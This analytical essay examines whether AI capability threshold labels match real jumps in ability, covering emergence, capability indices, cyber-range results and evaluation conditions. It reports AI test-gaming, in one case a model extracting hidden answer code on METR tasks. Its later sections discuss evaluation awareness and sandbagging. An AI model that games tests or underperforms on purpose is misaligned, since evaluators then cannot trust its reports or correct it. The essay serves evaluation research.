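Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues (2025) that may explain such turning points. The researchers mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. When the biographies made up too small a share of the mixture, the model memorized almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above a certain share or model size, it began to learn them, and the change was sharp even in the loss. The researchers attribute this to the model's limited capacity, which training allocates to whatever reduces the loss most, so a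 rare kind of knowledge gets none until the more useful kinds have enough.

An experiment by Zhao and colleagues (2026), also described in the survey, suggests that both sides may be partly right. For some small tasks, such as counting, they trained 200 to 250 small networks at each size, identical except for their random starting values. Near the size where the ability appears, the networks fell into two clusters, one that had learned the task and one that had not. The share that had learned it rose smoothly with size. If that share goes from 40% to 60%, the most common result changes from failure to success. A researcher who trains one network per size may therefore see a jump or a gradual rise, depending on luck.

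This is the clearest evidence here of a break in structure. The clusters also appeared in real language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, after the researchers reset part of each network and trained it further with 80 different random starts. The clusters remained under a continuous score. But they are groups of repeated runs of one design, and nobody trains a leading model 80 times, so we don't know whether runs at that scale would cluster in the same way.

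The largest comparison found no sharp transitions, although the curves bent and sometimes fell. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) analyzed two snapshots of a public leaderboard, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, on 12 tests. This is good evidence against a universal size at which abilities appear, but weaker evidence against jumps within a family of models, because if each family jumps at a different size, the average over all families will be a gentle slope.

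### Sudden changes during training

A single model can also change abruptly during training. In *grokking*, a small network memorizes its training examples but fails on new ones, then much later starts to solve new ones almost perfectly. Most demonstrations use artificial problems such as modular arithmetic, though Berti and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration on questions about real-world facts. Another example is the *induction head*, a part of a language model that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2022 that these heads form within a short stretch of early training.

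Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a similar change in a model with 3.6 million parameters that learned to write Shakespearean text one character at a time. They trained it five times. Between epochs 230 and 250 of 600 (an epoch is one pass through the training text), the average length of its correct words began to rise sharply, from about 1.5 characters to 2.5. The variety of misspelled words peaked at about the same time and then collapsed. These changes were not visible in the loss curve.

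Hong and Hong argue that the transition can't be an artifact of scoring because several continuous measures changed together. This is less convincing because they calculated all the measures from the same generated text, after sorting its words into correct and incorrect. A word like "you" counts as correct only if all three letters are right, so the chance of getting it right is again the product of the chances at each step. The fastest growth in correct vocabulary was also spread over a quarter of the training, from about epoch 250 to 400. They acknowledge that they tested only one design and one small dataset.

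A real transition during training may not cause a difference between finished models. If every model in a family goes through it early in training, they all have the ability by the time the developer tests them. The transition matters for threshold labels only if one release stopped training before reaching it and the next release got past it.

### When only the finished task counts

Another reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is that their mathematics is right but the steep curve is not an illusion. A translation with 30 correct sentences out of 32 is useful, but a computer program with two fatal errors in 32 lines may do nothing. For the program, the all-or-nothing score measures what the user cares about, and a model whose score rises from 3% to 52% has become far more useful. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves note that the best score arguably depends on what people want from the model.

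A small change in a model can produce a large jump in its score. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of OpenAI's 15 simulated attacks, while its predecessor completed eight. If each attack took ten equally difficult, independent steps, the success rate per step would have risen only from about 94% to 98%.

### Sudden, unpredictable, new in kind

The word "emergent" combines three claims that can be true separately. For example, water freezes suddenly, but we can predict when from its temperature. A child's talent for chess may develop slowly and still surprise everyone.

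Most of the evidence so far concerns suddenness. Whether a rise is predictable depends partly on how carefully developers measure weak models. In the 32-step example, a model with an 80% success rate per step completes the whole task about once in 1,260 attempts. A developer who runs the task enough times can measure that rate, work out the success rate per step, and forecast how later models will perform. Berti and colleagues list PassUntil, which repeats a task until the model passes, and methods that forecast scores from the loss or from easier substitute tasks.

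Such forecasts are sensitive to small errors. If the next model's success rate per step turns out to be 96% instead of 94%, it will complete the 32-step task 27% of the time instead of 14%. Forecasting is harder still if scores behave as Du and colleagues found, because every model before the turning point performs at chance, so earlier scores can't be used to predict where the turning point is. If training runs fall into two clusters, a developer might be able to estimate the chance that the next run succeeds, but not predict whether it will.

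The older curves are a poor guide to current reasoning models. Developers train these models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and let them work longer on each problem. Neither the number of parameters nor the loss from the original training captures the resulting gains. A model that learns to notice and repair its mistakes could also improve abruptly on long tasks. If it can retry each failed step once, a 90% success rate per step becomes 99%, and its chance of finishing a 32-step task rises from 3% to 72%. *Agentic Large Language Models*, published in October 2026, still calls the suddenness of emergent abilities contested, citing the same papers from 2022 and 2023.

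Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that disputes over scoring miss the question of whether an ability is new in kind, which depends on how the model works. He calls an ability emergent if it belongs to the network as a whole and nobody can derive it from the behavior of single neurons, and he gives recognizing cats as an example. But a network can get better at recognizing cats very gradually, so emergence in this sense doesn't imply a sudden jump in ability.

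Berti and colleagues prefer a stricter standard, which they take from Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025). Researchers would have to find a simple mechanism inside the model that explains the ability, and show that changing the mechanism changes the behavior. A score curve, smooth or steep, can't provide that evidence. Researchers have begun to find such mechanisms for a few abilities, but they haven't tested most of the 137 that Wei and colleagues listed.

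## Did the models that received new labels break with the trend?

To see whether progress sped up around the time of a new label, a researcher has to put the labeled models on a continuous scale with dates and compare them with earlier models. A plot of score against model size doesn't show this.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is such a scale for general capability. It comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. The index combines nearly 40 benchmarks because each is useful only for a while. Models too weak for a benchmark all score close to zero, and models too strong for it all score close to 100%. The index estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability, so it can compare models from different years. Epoch AI fixes the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025.

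### The bend came before the labels

In the scores Epoch AI used in September 2026, the record rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Scores rose about 6 points a year among record-setting models until reasoning models arrived in September 2024, and have risen about 14 points a year among record-setting reasoning models since. The trend line for these reasoning models also starts about 4.7 points above the line for the other models, so scores jumped once in addition to rising faster.

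Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the acceleration was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each data series and checking which best predicted scores over the following six months. It covered four series: ECI; an index of math tests; METR's time horizon (the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate); and WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks. All but WeirdML showed strong evidence of acceleration, and were best predicted by two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. But several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so the data don't firmly establish whether the acceleration was sudden or gradual.

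WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their training on these conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest acceleration. The other three measures draw heavily on programming and math, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well, so progress in biology may not have sped up as much.

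The date of the bend is uncertain too. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put it in April 2024 and estimated the pace at about 8 points a year before then and 15 after. On either date, the bend came well before the labels. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, eight months after the first reasoning models.

The next table compares three models that received precautionary labels with Epoch's trend for reasoning models on their release dates.

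| Model | Reason for the label | ECI | Trend on that date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | CBRN-3 | 143.0 | 147.1 | −4.1 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | High, biology | 150.0 | 150.1 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High, cybersecurity | 156.2 | 157.1 | −0.9 |

None of the three models was above the trend. Opus 4 wasn't the most capable model on this index when it was released, since OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.1 five weeks earlier.

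This comparison is slightly unfair, because Epoch used GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex to draw the line. A fairer test fits a straight line to only the nine reasoning models that set a record before GPT-5.3-Codex. That line predicts a score of 156.2 on GPT-5.3-Codex's release date, which is what the model scored. It predicts 157.2, 159.0 and 160.7 for the next three record-setters, which scored 158.6, 161.7 and 162.5. All three scored slightly above the line, but Epoch's 90% intervals for these models extend about three points either way, so this isn't clear evidence of another bend.

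Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical", came out two days after the date of these data. Epoch's trend predicts a score of 165.3 for a record-setting model released that day, with a 90% range from 162.0 to 170.8. A score in the 160s would therefore be ordinary progress for Astra.

Small differences on the index mean little, because Epoch's estimates change between editions. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by two points in one edition, but GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead in the September 2026 data.

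A bigger limitation is that capability thresholds concern particular dangers, and a model can be average overall but exceptional in one area. These scores are good evidence that the labels didn't coincide with a jump in general capability, but weak evidence about the models' abilities in biology and cyberattacks.

### One model, many rates of progress

General capability matters most for the thresholds in AI research, some of which depend on the pace of progress. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, proposed a rule that would apply to every company. A model crosses the threshold if progress up to its release was at least five times as fast as the baseline over at least three months. They measure the rate as follows:

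rate = (new model's score − earlier model's score) / time between their releases

They applied the rule to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, and which scored 161 on the company's own version of ECI. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was only two months old, so under the rule they had to compare Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.5, which had scored 145 in November. The gain was 16 points in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year. For the baseline, they used the gain from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 16 points in 357 days, or 16.4 a year. Progress was 2.66 times as fast as the baseline, far below the threshold of five. To cross it, Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175, a gain of 30 points in four and a half months. The best models on Epoch's index took almost two years, from mid-2024 to spring 2026, to gain that much.

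Anterola and colleagues also calculated the rate from Opus 4.6 and got 3.29, but the result depends even more on the baseline. They suggest using data from 2024, or from 2018 to 2024. Their baseline, however, ends with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model from February 2025, so it includes part of the acceleration the rule is meant to detect.

The next table shows the same calculation with other baselines and time spans. The longest span runs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had 138 points on Anthropic's scale, to Mythos Preview.

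| Baseline, in points a year | 61 days | 134 days | 407 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.4, used by Anterola and colleagues | 3.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 14, Epoch's trend for reasoning models | 3.8 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 12, Anthropic's best models within 2024, on Epoch's scale | 4.5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 8, Epoch's estimate for the period before April 2024 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| 6, Epoch's trend for non-reasoning models | 9.0 | 7.3 | 3.4 |

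Every row except the first mixes two versions of the index, so the figures in those rows are approximate. Anthropic's scores for the four older Claude models are three to five points lower than Epoch's, but the gaps between models' scores are similar.

Over 134 days, Mythos Preview crosses the fivefold threshold only with a baseline of 8 points a year or less. If the threshold were a doubling, it would cross with every baseline over 134 days, but only with the two lowest over 407 days. So the same model can be far below the threshold or well above it, depending on the baseline, period and multiple chosen.

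Measurement error also makes the ratio of 2.66 uncertain. If the scores of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.5 are about as uncertain as Epoch's scores for similar models, and their errors are independent, the ratio could be anywhere from about 2.0 to 3.3. Over 134 days, that range leaves a doubling in doubt but does not reach a fivefold increase.

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, which it explains as two years of ordinary progress in one year. Anterola and colleagues show that this can require the same amount of extra progress as OpenAI's fivefold rate. A company that moves at twice the baseline for a year gains one extra year of progress. A company that moves at five times the baseline for three months makes 15 months of progress, so it also gains one extra year. This assumes that OpenAI's "several months" means three. If it means six, OpenAI's threshold requires two extra years.

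Two companies can also gain the same extra year of progress and be classified differently. A company that progresses at a steady doubled rate for a year meets Anthropic's description without reaching the fivefold rate. The common rule is supposed to be a minimum for all the companies, but it would miss some cases that Anthropic's threshold is meant to catch.

If the baseline moved with recent progress, a company could speed up a little every year and never break with its trend. Fixing the baseline in the past prevents this, but it can also keep counting an old acceleration as new. For example, the pace on Epoch's index had roughly doubled by the end of 2024, when developers adopted a new way of training models that few people would call automated research.

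Anthropic's criterion deals with this by adding a second condition, that it must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to the automation of research or engineering and not to other causes, such as more staff or computing power. The baseline is the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Nobody can observe that pace once AI is helping, so Anthropic has to estimate it. A benchmark index can show that progress sped up, but an outsider would need to know how much computing power and labor went into each model to find the cause. Anterola and colleagues suggest looking at such data where companies publish them. They also argue that faster progress may call for more safeguards whatever its cause, because every other risk then arrives sooner.

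An error of 2% would be enough to move METR's estimate of 1.97, which Zinner reported, across Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic relied on expected progress when it later concluded that it had met the threshold. Its criterion allows this, but past scores can't confirm or refute that expectation.

A rule based on past releases has the opposite weakness. It reacts late because it measures progress made before the newest model was available to help with research. A company could also make its progress look slower by holding back a finished model for a few months.

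### Cyberattacks, the best case for a break

The evidence for a break is much stronger in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models self-contained hacking tasks and estimates the longest task, measured by how long experts need, that a model would complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The first rate multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8 a year, and the second by almost 6.

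Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI put the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, at 16 minutes. If that had doubled every 4.7 months, it would have reached 40 to 50 minutes by spring 2026. Instead, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. The comparison is rough because Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend line, but the difference is too large for that to explain all of it.

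It is hard to say how far the two models exceeded the trend, because they nearly always solved the longest tasks and the tests could no longer show at what length they would start to fail. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and few human completion times for them. It also fitted its trend to a small number of models, although leaving out any one of them changed the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI wrote that it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a faster trend.

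This apparent break didn't come with a new label. Anthropic has no cyber threshold for Mythos Preview to cross, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, after its first "High" rating in cybersecurity and before its first "Critical" one. The break didn't show up in general capability either. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 on ECI, slightly below Epoch's trend of 160.1 for that date.

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack on a small company network without active defenses. An early version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A later version succeeded in six of ten. AISI reported three of ten for GPT-5.5.

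Ten attempts are too few to show that a rise from zero completions to three reflects a new ability. A model that completes the attack a quarter of the time will still fail all ten attempts in about 6% of such tests. The average number of steps completed is more informative. In the earlier hypothetical task of 32 equal, independent steps, a model that averages 12 steps before its first failure will probably complete at most one or two of ten attacks, and often none, though it already gets more than a third of the way through on average. When completions double from 30% to 60%, the average rises only from about 18 steps to 25. Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum cyber threshold that a model crosses as soon as it completes this range even once. Such a threshold is easy to audit, but it can make a model's label change suddenly when capability has risen steadily. They also cite Folkerts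 and colleagues (2026), who ran models on this range, as evidence that success rises log-linearly with capability, which would be a steady increase.

Results also depend on how many tokens a model may read and write during the attack. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens on its ranges and expects that models would do even better with more. Newer models gain the most from a higher limit, so progress between generations looks faster under a high limit than under a low one. On the separate hacking tasks, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. GPT-5.5 sometimes failed one of the six longest tasks under that limit but solved it on every attempt without the limit.

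The newest results do show a difference between models on either side of a label. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported on a harder range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates "Critical", and its successor solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor OpenAI had released less than two months before GPT-6 Astra, never did. OpenAI's launch announcement had described Astra as "a significant jump in cyber capabilities", and this result supports that description better than any general index does.

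This result still doesn't prove a jump in the underlying ability. It covers one range, and a model succeeded only if it recovered the password hash of an administrator account, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol failed at the first obstacle or the last. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) also describes a flaw in the setup, a misconfigured router that let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. If finding that shortcut was the hardest part, a single insight could separate a model that always fails from one that always succeeds. The range was also easier than a real network because it had no human defenders and AISI had switched off some protections for technical reasons. Those conditions don't by themselves explain why only the newer models solved it.

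GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every completed run, so the success rate doesn't show the progress between them, but run times do. The typical run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

AISI also saw behavior it had never seen on its earlier ranges. The models formed hypotheses about the defenses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute called progress since April "striking" and saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow down. This makes it more plausible that the spring results were the start of a faster trend. But AISI's doubling times come from the older, shorter tasks, and a new range with no earlier scores can't extend that trend line. So Astra may have been a large step, but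 no larger than the steps since April would have predicted.

### Do models fall into two groups?

A bend in a trend doesn't show that models fall into distinct groups. Psychologists use taxometric analysis to test for such groups, but it is hard to apply to AI models.

The sample of models is too small. The usual recommendation is at least 300 people, and Epoch's September 2026 data contain about 230 models released since 2023. These models also aren't independent, as randomly chosen people would be. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna on the same day, and models from one family probably share much of their training data and methods. Four developers made 34 of the 58 models from 2026. It is also unclear what population the sample should represent. Developers decide which models to build, and Epoch AI gives priority to testing the most advanced ones, so its coverage of small models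 is patchier.

Adding older models makes the sample larger but can create a false category. In Epoch's data, the best model from 2023 scored 126.2 and the weakest from 2026 scored 142.4. A researcher who pooled only those two years would find two groups separated by about 16 points, even though models from 2024 and 2025 completely fill that gap.

The benchmarks also complicate taxometric analysis. Scores on good tests of capability should correlate among weak models and among strong ones, and this correlation within each group, called nuisance covariance, makes taxometric results ambiguous. Another problem is that many models haven't taken every test.

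An index such as ECI doesn't avoid these problems, because it assumes a continuous scale. Epoch's math index, for example, uses the logistic item curve from the first section to place every model on a single ability scale. Both this curve and a factor analysis of benchmark scores can fit well whether the models are spread evenly or bunched at two points.

Large groups should still leave some trace in the scores. Here is how the 58 models from 2026 are distributed on ECI:

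| ECI | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 142 to 145 | 6 |
| 145 to 148 | 9 |
| 148 to 151 | 11 |
| 151 to 154 | 7 |
| 154 to 157 | 15 |
| 157 to 160 | 6 |
| 160 to 163 | 4 |

There are slightly fewer models in the middle of the scale, but no empty region. The widest gap between neighboring models is 2.2 points, between 158.9 and 161.1, which is less than the uncertainty in the scores on either side. GPT-5.3-Codex, despite its "High" label, is in the most crowded part of the scale. This crude check covers only general capability, so it wouldn't reveal a group of models that stand out only at cyberattacks.

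Reasoning models are the closest thing to a natural category in these data because developers train them differently, but their scores still overlap with those of other models. GPT-4.5, the strongest non-reasoning model that Epoch AI lists, scored higher than three of the seven reasoning models released before it. Epoch AI says the division isn't clear-cut, because developers also gave models more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning over the same few months.

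A better test for cybersecurity would use several ranges that require different skills and record how many steps each model completes. If GPT-5.6 Sol and similar models stopped early on all of them while Astra and its successors finished, and few models landed in between, that would be good evidence that the models fall into two groups. The test would also need to include models from other developers, which AISI plans to test. So far, AISI has published Zero Energy results for three models, all made by OpenAI.

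## How much does a label depend on the conditions of the test?

Two models can score differently because the models differ or because evaluators tested them differently. Evaluators can isolate the effect of testing by varying the test conditions for one model while keeping its weights fixed. They choose the prompt, tools, harness, computing budget, number of attempts and scoring rule, and any of these choices can move a result across a cut score.

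### One model in two harnesses

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI models on puzzles, published two very different scores for it on the same benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games without instructions, and its score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people need. The two scores show how much a harness, the software that connects a model to a test, can affect a result, although ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test a dangerous capability.

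ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores in two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations, using features that OpenAI had designed for its models.

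| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's headline scores were 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the other. They come from different levels of effort, but at maximum effort the gap is still 36 points. With a hypothetical cut score of 80%, Astra fails at every level of effort in the Standard harness and passes at every level in the other. With a cut score of 50%, the label also depends on effort, because Astra passes in the Standard harness only at the three highest levels.

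Mixing the two harnesses also exaggerates progress between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness, a gap of 92 points. When both models use the Standard harness, the gap is 55 points, which is still very large.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by discarding the model's private reasoning after every action and dropping the oldest messages once the history grew too long. Changing these two settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. With a cutoff of 25%, the same model would have fallen below the threshold under the official settings and above it under the changed ones.

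OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings it uses in its own products. It benefits from the higher scores those settings produce, but the advice makes sense for tests of dangerous capabilities, since an attacker would probably use the same settings. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness to compare all models through the same interface, and now reports results from both setups.

Other benchmarks show similar effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, a 2026 position paper, cites score differences of up to nearly 48 percentage points between harnesses for a single model on a small set of programming tasks. On a larger set, changing the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. If the effect differs between models, evaluators can't correct for it by adding the same number of points to every score.

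Even the form of a prompt can affect a model's score. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an AISI test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in which scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the prompt was a question. Computing budgets also matter, as AISI's token limits on its cyber tests showed.

### Three ways to count cheating

Scores can also change without anyone running the model again. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

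METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If a developer had set a cutoff of 40 hours, a normal working week, the model would have missed it under METR's usual rule and passed under the other two. But the interval for the rule that discards the attempts runs from well below 40 hours to more than five working years, so a developer who took it into account could not tell whether the model had passed. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

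A model that steals an answer hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it might have been able to. Scoring the attempt as a failure may understate the model's programming ability, and scoring it as a success may overstate it. If the threshold concerns hacking, breaking into the test environment is itself relevant evidence. METR thinks that the prompt and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the scoring rule matters more under some prompts than others.

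METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in capabilities. That was reasonable given that the main measurement had failed, but an evaluator who relies on the trend is less likely to notice a model that departs from it.

A label can also depend on how refusals are scored. Astra passed OpenAI's multiple-choice biology test with refusals counted as correct. It would have failed if they had counted as wrong, but would still have passed, with about 86%, if they had been left out.

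### How reliable, and in how many tries?

A time horizon also depends on the success rate the evaluator requires. METR uses 50% for its headline figures, while AISI uses 80% for its hacking tasks. The same model's horizon can be much shorter at 80% than at 50%, as the logistic item curve from the first section shows if difficulty is measured in doublings of task length.

Suppose a hypothetical model has a 50% time horizon of 10 hours and a steepness *a* of 0.6. Its success rate reaches 80% on tasks about 2.3 doublings shorter (ln 4 / 0.6), so its 80% time horizon is about 2 hours. With a cutoff of 5 hours, the model gets the label if the cutoff applies to the 50% time horizon, but not if it applies to the 80% time horizon.

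Allowing repeated attempts, in contrast, lengthens the time horizon. If the model gets ten independent attempts at each task and needs only one success, a 6.7% chance of success per attempt is enough for it to complete the task half the time. On the same curve, its 50% time horizon rises from 10 hours to about 210 hours. The higher figure is an upper limit, because real attempts often fail for the same reason and someone has to recognize the attempt that worked.

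How reliably a model must succeed to count as capable depends on the danger. An attacker who can retry unnoticed needs only one success, but an attacker with only one chance needs a reliable model. If a threshold doesn't specify the required reliability, whoever designs the test has to choose it.

Measurement error is often as large as these differences. METR put the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is almost five times the bottom, which is about the same as the ratio between the two time horizons in the example.

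### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model can tell, or suspects, that someone is testing it. This matters if the model then behaves differently than it would in real use.

Researchers have measured both how well models can recognize a test and how often they mention unprompted that they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had 12 models judge whether transcripts came from evaluations or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, and leading closed models also scored well above chance.

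Unprompted suspicion is less common and varies a lot. *The Evaluation Differential* cites a rate of roughly 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) found that 11 of 15 models had rates below 5% in every condition. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, reasoning traces suggested suspicion in 19% of hazardous episodes with a single exchange and 6% of those with continuous control. Most of these cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

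All these rates depend on what a model writes in its visible reasoning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that they are only lower bounds, since a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it showed suspicion that it was being tested and in 39% of the others. If suspicion made the model more careful, tests underestimate how often it would act unsafely in real use. But an obviously dangerous task could cause both the suspicion and the caution, and *SayDo* found that such suspicion had no systematic effect on outcomes.

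For a capability threshold, the main worry is deliberate underperformance, or *sandbagging*. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to check whether a low score reflects limited ability or something else, such as refusals or sandbagging. The rates above don't show how common sandbagging is, because a model can classify a situation as a likely test and still perform at its full ability.

Even occasional sandbagging would weaken a rule-out. In the earlier hypothetical test, a model that failed had about a 1% chance of being above the threshold. If models above the threshold deliberately failed one time in five when they would otherwise have passed, that chance would rise to about 5%. Evaluators may also decide they can't reach a verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model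 mentioned being tested so often.

### When the same score means the same ability

Psychologists have a name for the property that these tests often lack. A test has *measurement invariance* if people with the same ability have the same chance of each score, whatever group they belong to or setting they are in. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against giving AI models tests designed for humans, quotes a formal definition from the psychometrician William Meredith:

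F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the test score, ξ is the latent trait, g is the group and F is the distribution of scores. The equation means that once we know someone's ability, knowing their group doesn't help us predict their score any better.

*The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* describes the three steps psychologists usually use to check for invariance. *Configural* invariance requires that the same items measure the same traits in each group. *Metric* invariance also requires that a one-unit rise in ability has the same effect on the items in each group. *Scalar* invariance adds the requirement that people with equal ability get equal scores on average. If one of two bathroom scales reads two kilograms too high, both will show the same change when someone gains weight, but only one may show that the person weighs more than 80 kilograms.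 A cut score needs scalar invariance for the same reason.

Astra's results offer an unusually direct check of how the harness affects scores, because ARC Prize could test the same weights in two harnesses, whereas psychologists can't find two people whose abilities they know to be identical. If ability belongs to the weights alone, ARC-AGI-3 lacks scalar invariance across harnesses, meaning that equal ability can produce different expected scores depending on the harness.

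Comparing different developers' models is harder because nobody knows which ones have equal ability. Psychometricians therefore look for *differential item functioning* (DIF), where an item is easier for one group than for another among test-takers of similar estimated ability. In the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, researchers sort test-takers into ability bands and compare the groups' odds of passing the item within each band. If 8 of 10 models from one developer and 5 of 10 from another pass an item in the same band, the odds of passing are 4 to 1 for the first developer's models and 1 to 1 for the second's, so the odds ratio is 4. Researchers then combine the results from all bands into a single ratio, and a ratio far from 1 suggests DIF.

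Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, applied this procedure to 398 items from HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. When they matched models on a single overall score, 13 items worked differently for OpenAI and Anthropic models. When they matched models on separate scores for direct requests, requests within longer scenarios and copyright requests, only one item did. This suggests that the overall score combined several traits, although the narrower matching could also have hidden real differences between developers.

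The study also compared closed models with open ones. Closed models averaged 0.776 and open ones 0.507, but no item showed differential item functioning (DIF), so a large difference between groups is not evidence of an unfair test. However, modest DIF is hard to detect in groups as small as the study's 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models, so the lack of flagged items isn't strong evidence that the test is fair.

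*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) used a larger sample of 1,000 open models. When other families were compared with Llama models, the procedure flagged 42.9% of MMLU's items for Mixtral, 44.9% for Solar and 30.2% for Yi. But many of the models were near-copies, and the sample contained only 50 combinations of base family and size, so some of the flags may reflect what a single base model happened to learn. Even so, a short test drawn from these questions could favor one family by chance.

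DIF analysis can miss the effect of a harness. Researchers usually estimate ability from the test they are analyzing, so if a harness makes every item harder for one developer's models, those models look less able. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes a related problem in translated benchmarks. Language affects a model's overall performance, so it is unclear what it would mean to match models on ability across languages.

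The same issue affects cut scores based on human experts. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which language models took a human personality test and tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. A virology exam may not have this flaw, but a developer can't assume that a model has the same ability as an expert with the same score.

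### What the label describes

Whether scores from two harnesses conflict depends on what the label describes. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines an agent as a model paired with a harness. By that definition, Astra in the Standard harness and Astra in the Provider Adapter are different agents, and both scores can be right.

A threshold label could describe the weights, the model with a particular harness, or the deployed product, including its safeguards. The frameworks mostly apply their labels to "the model", but many of their thresholds describe actions that weights can't perform alone, such as attacking a computer network. OpenAI says Astra's "Critical" rating describes what the model can do "with the right tools and access". It takes the deployed product's safeguards into account when it judges whether severe harm is likely.

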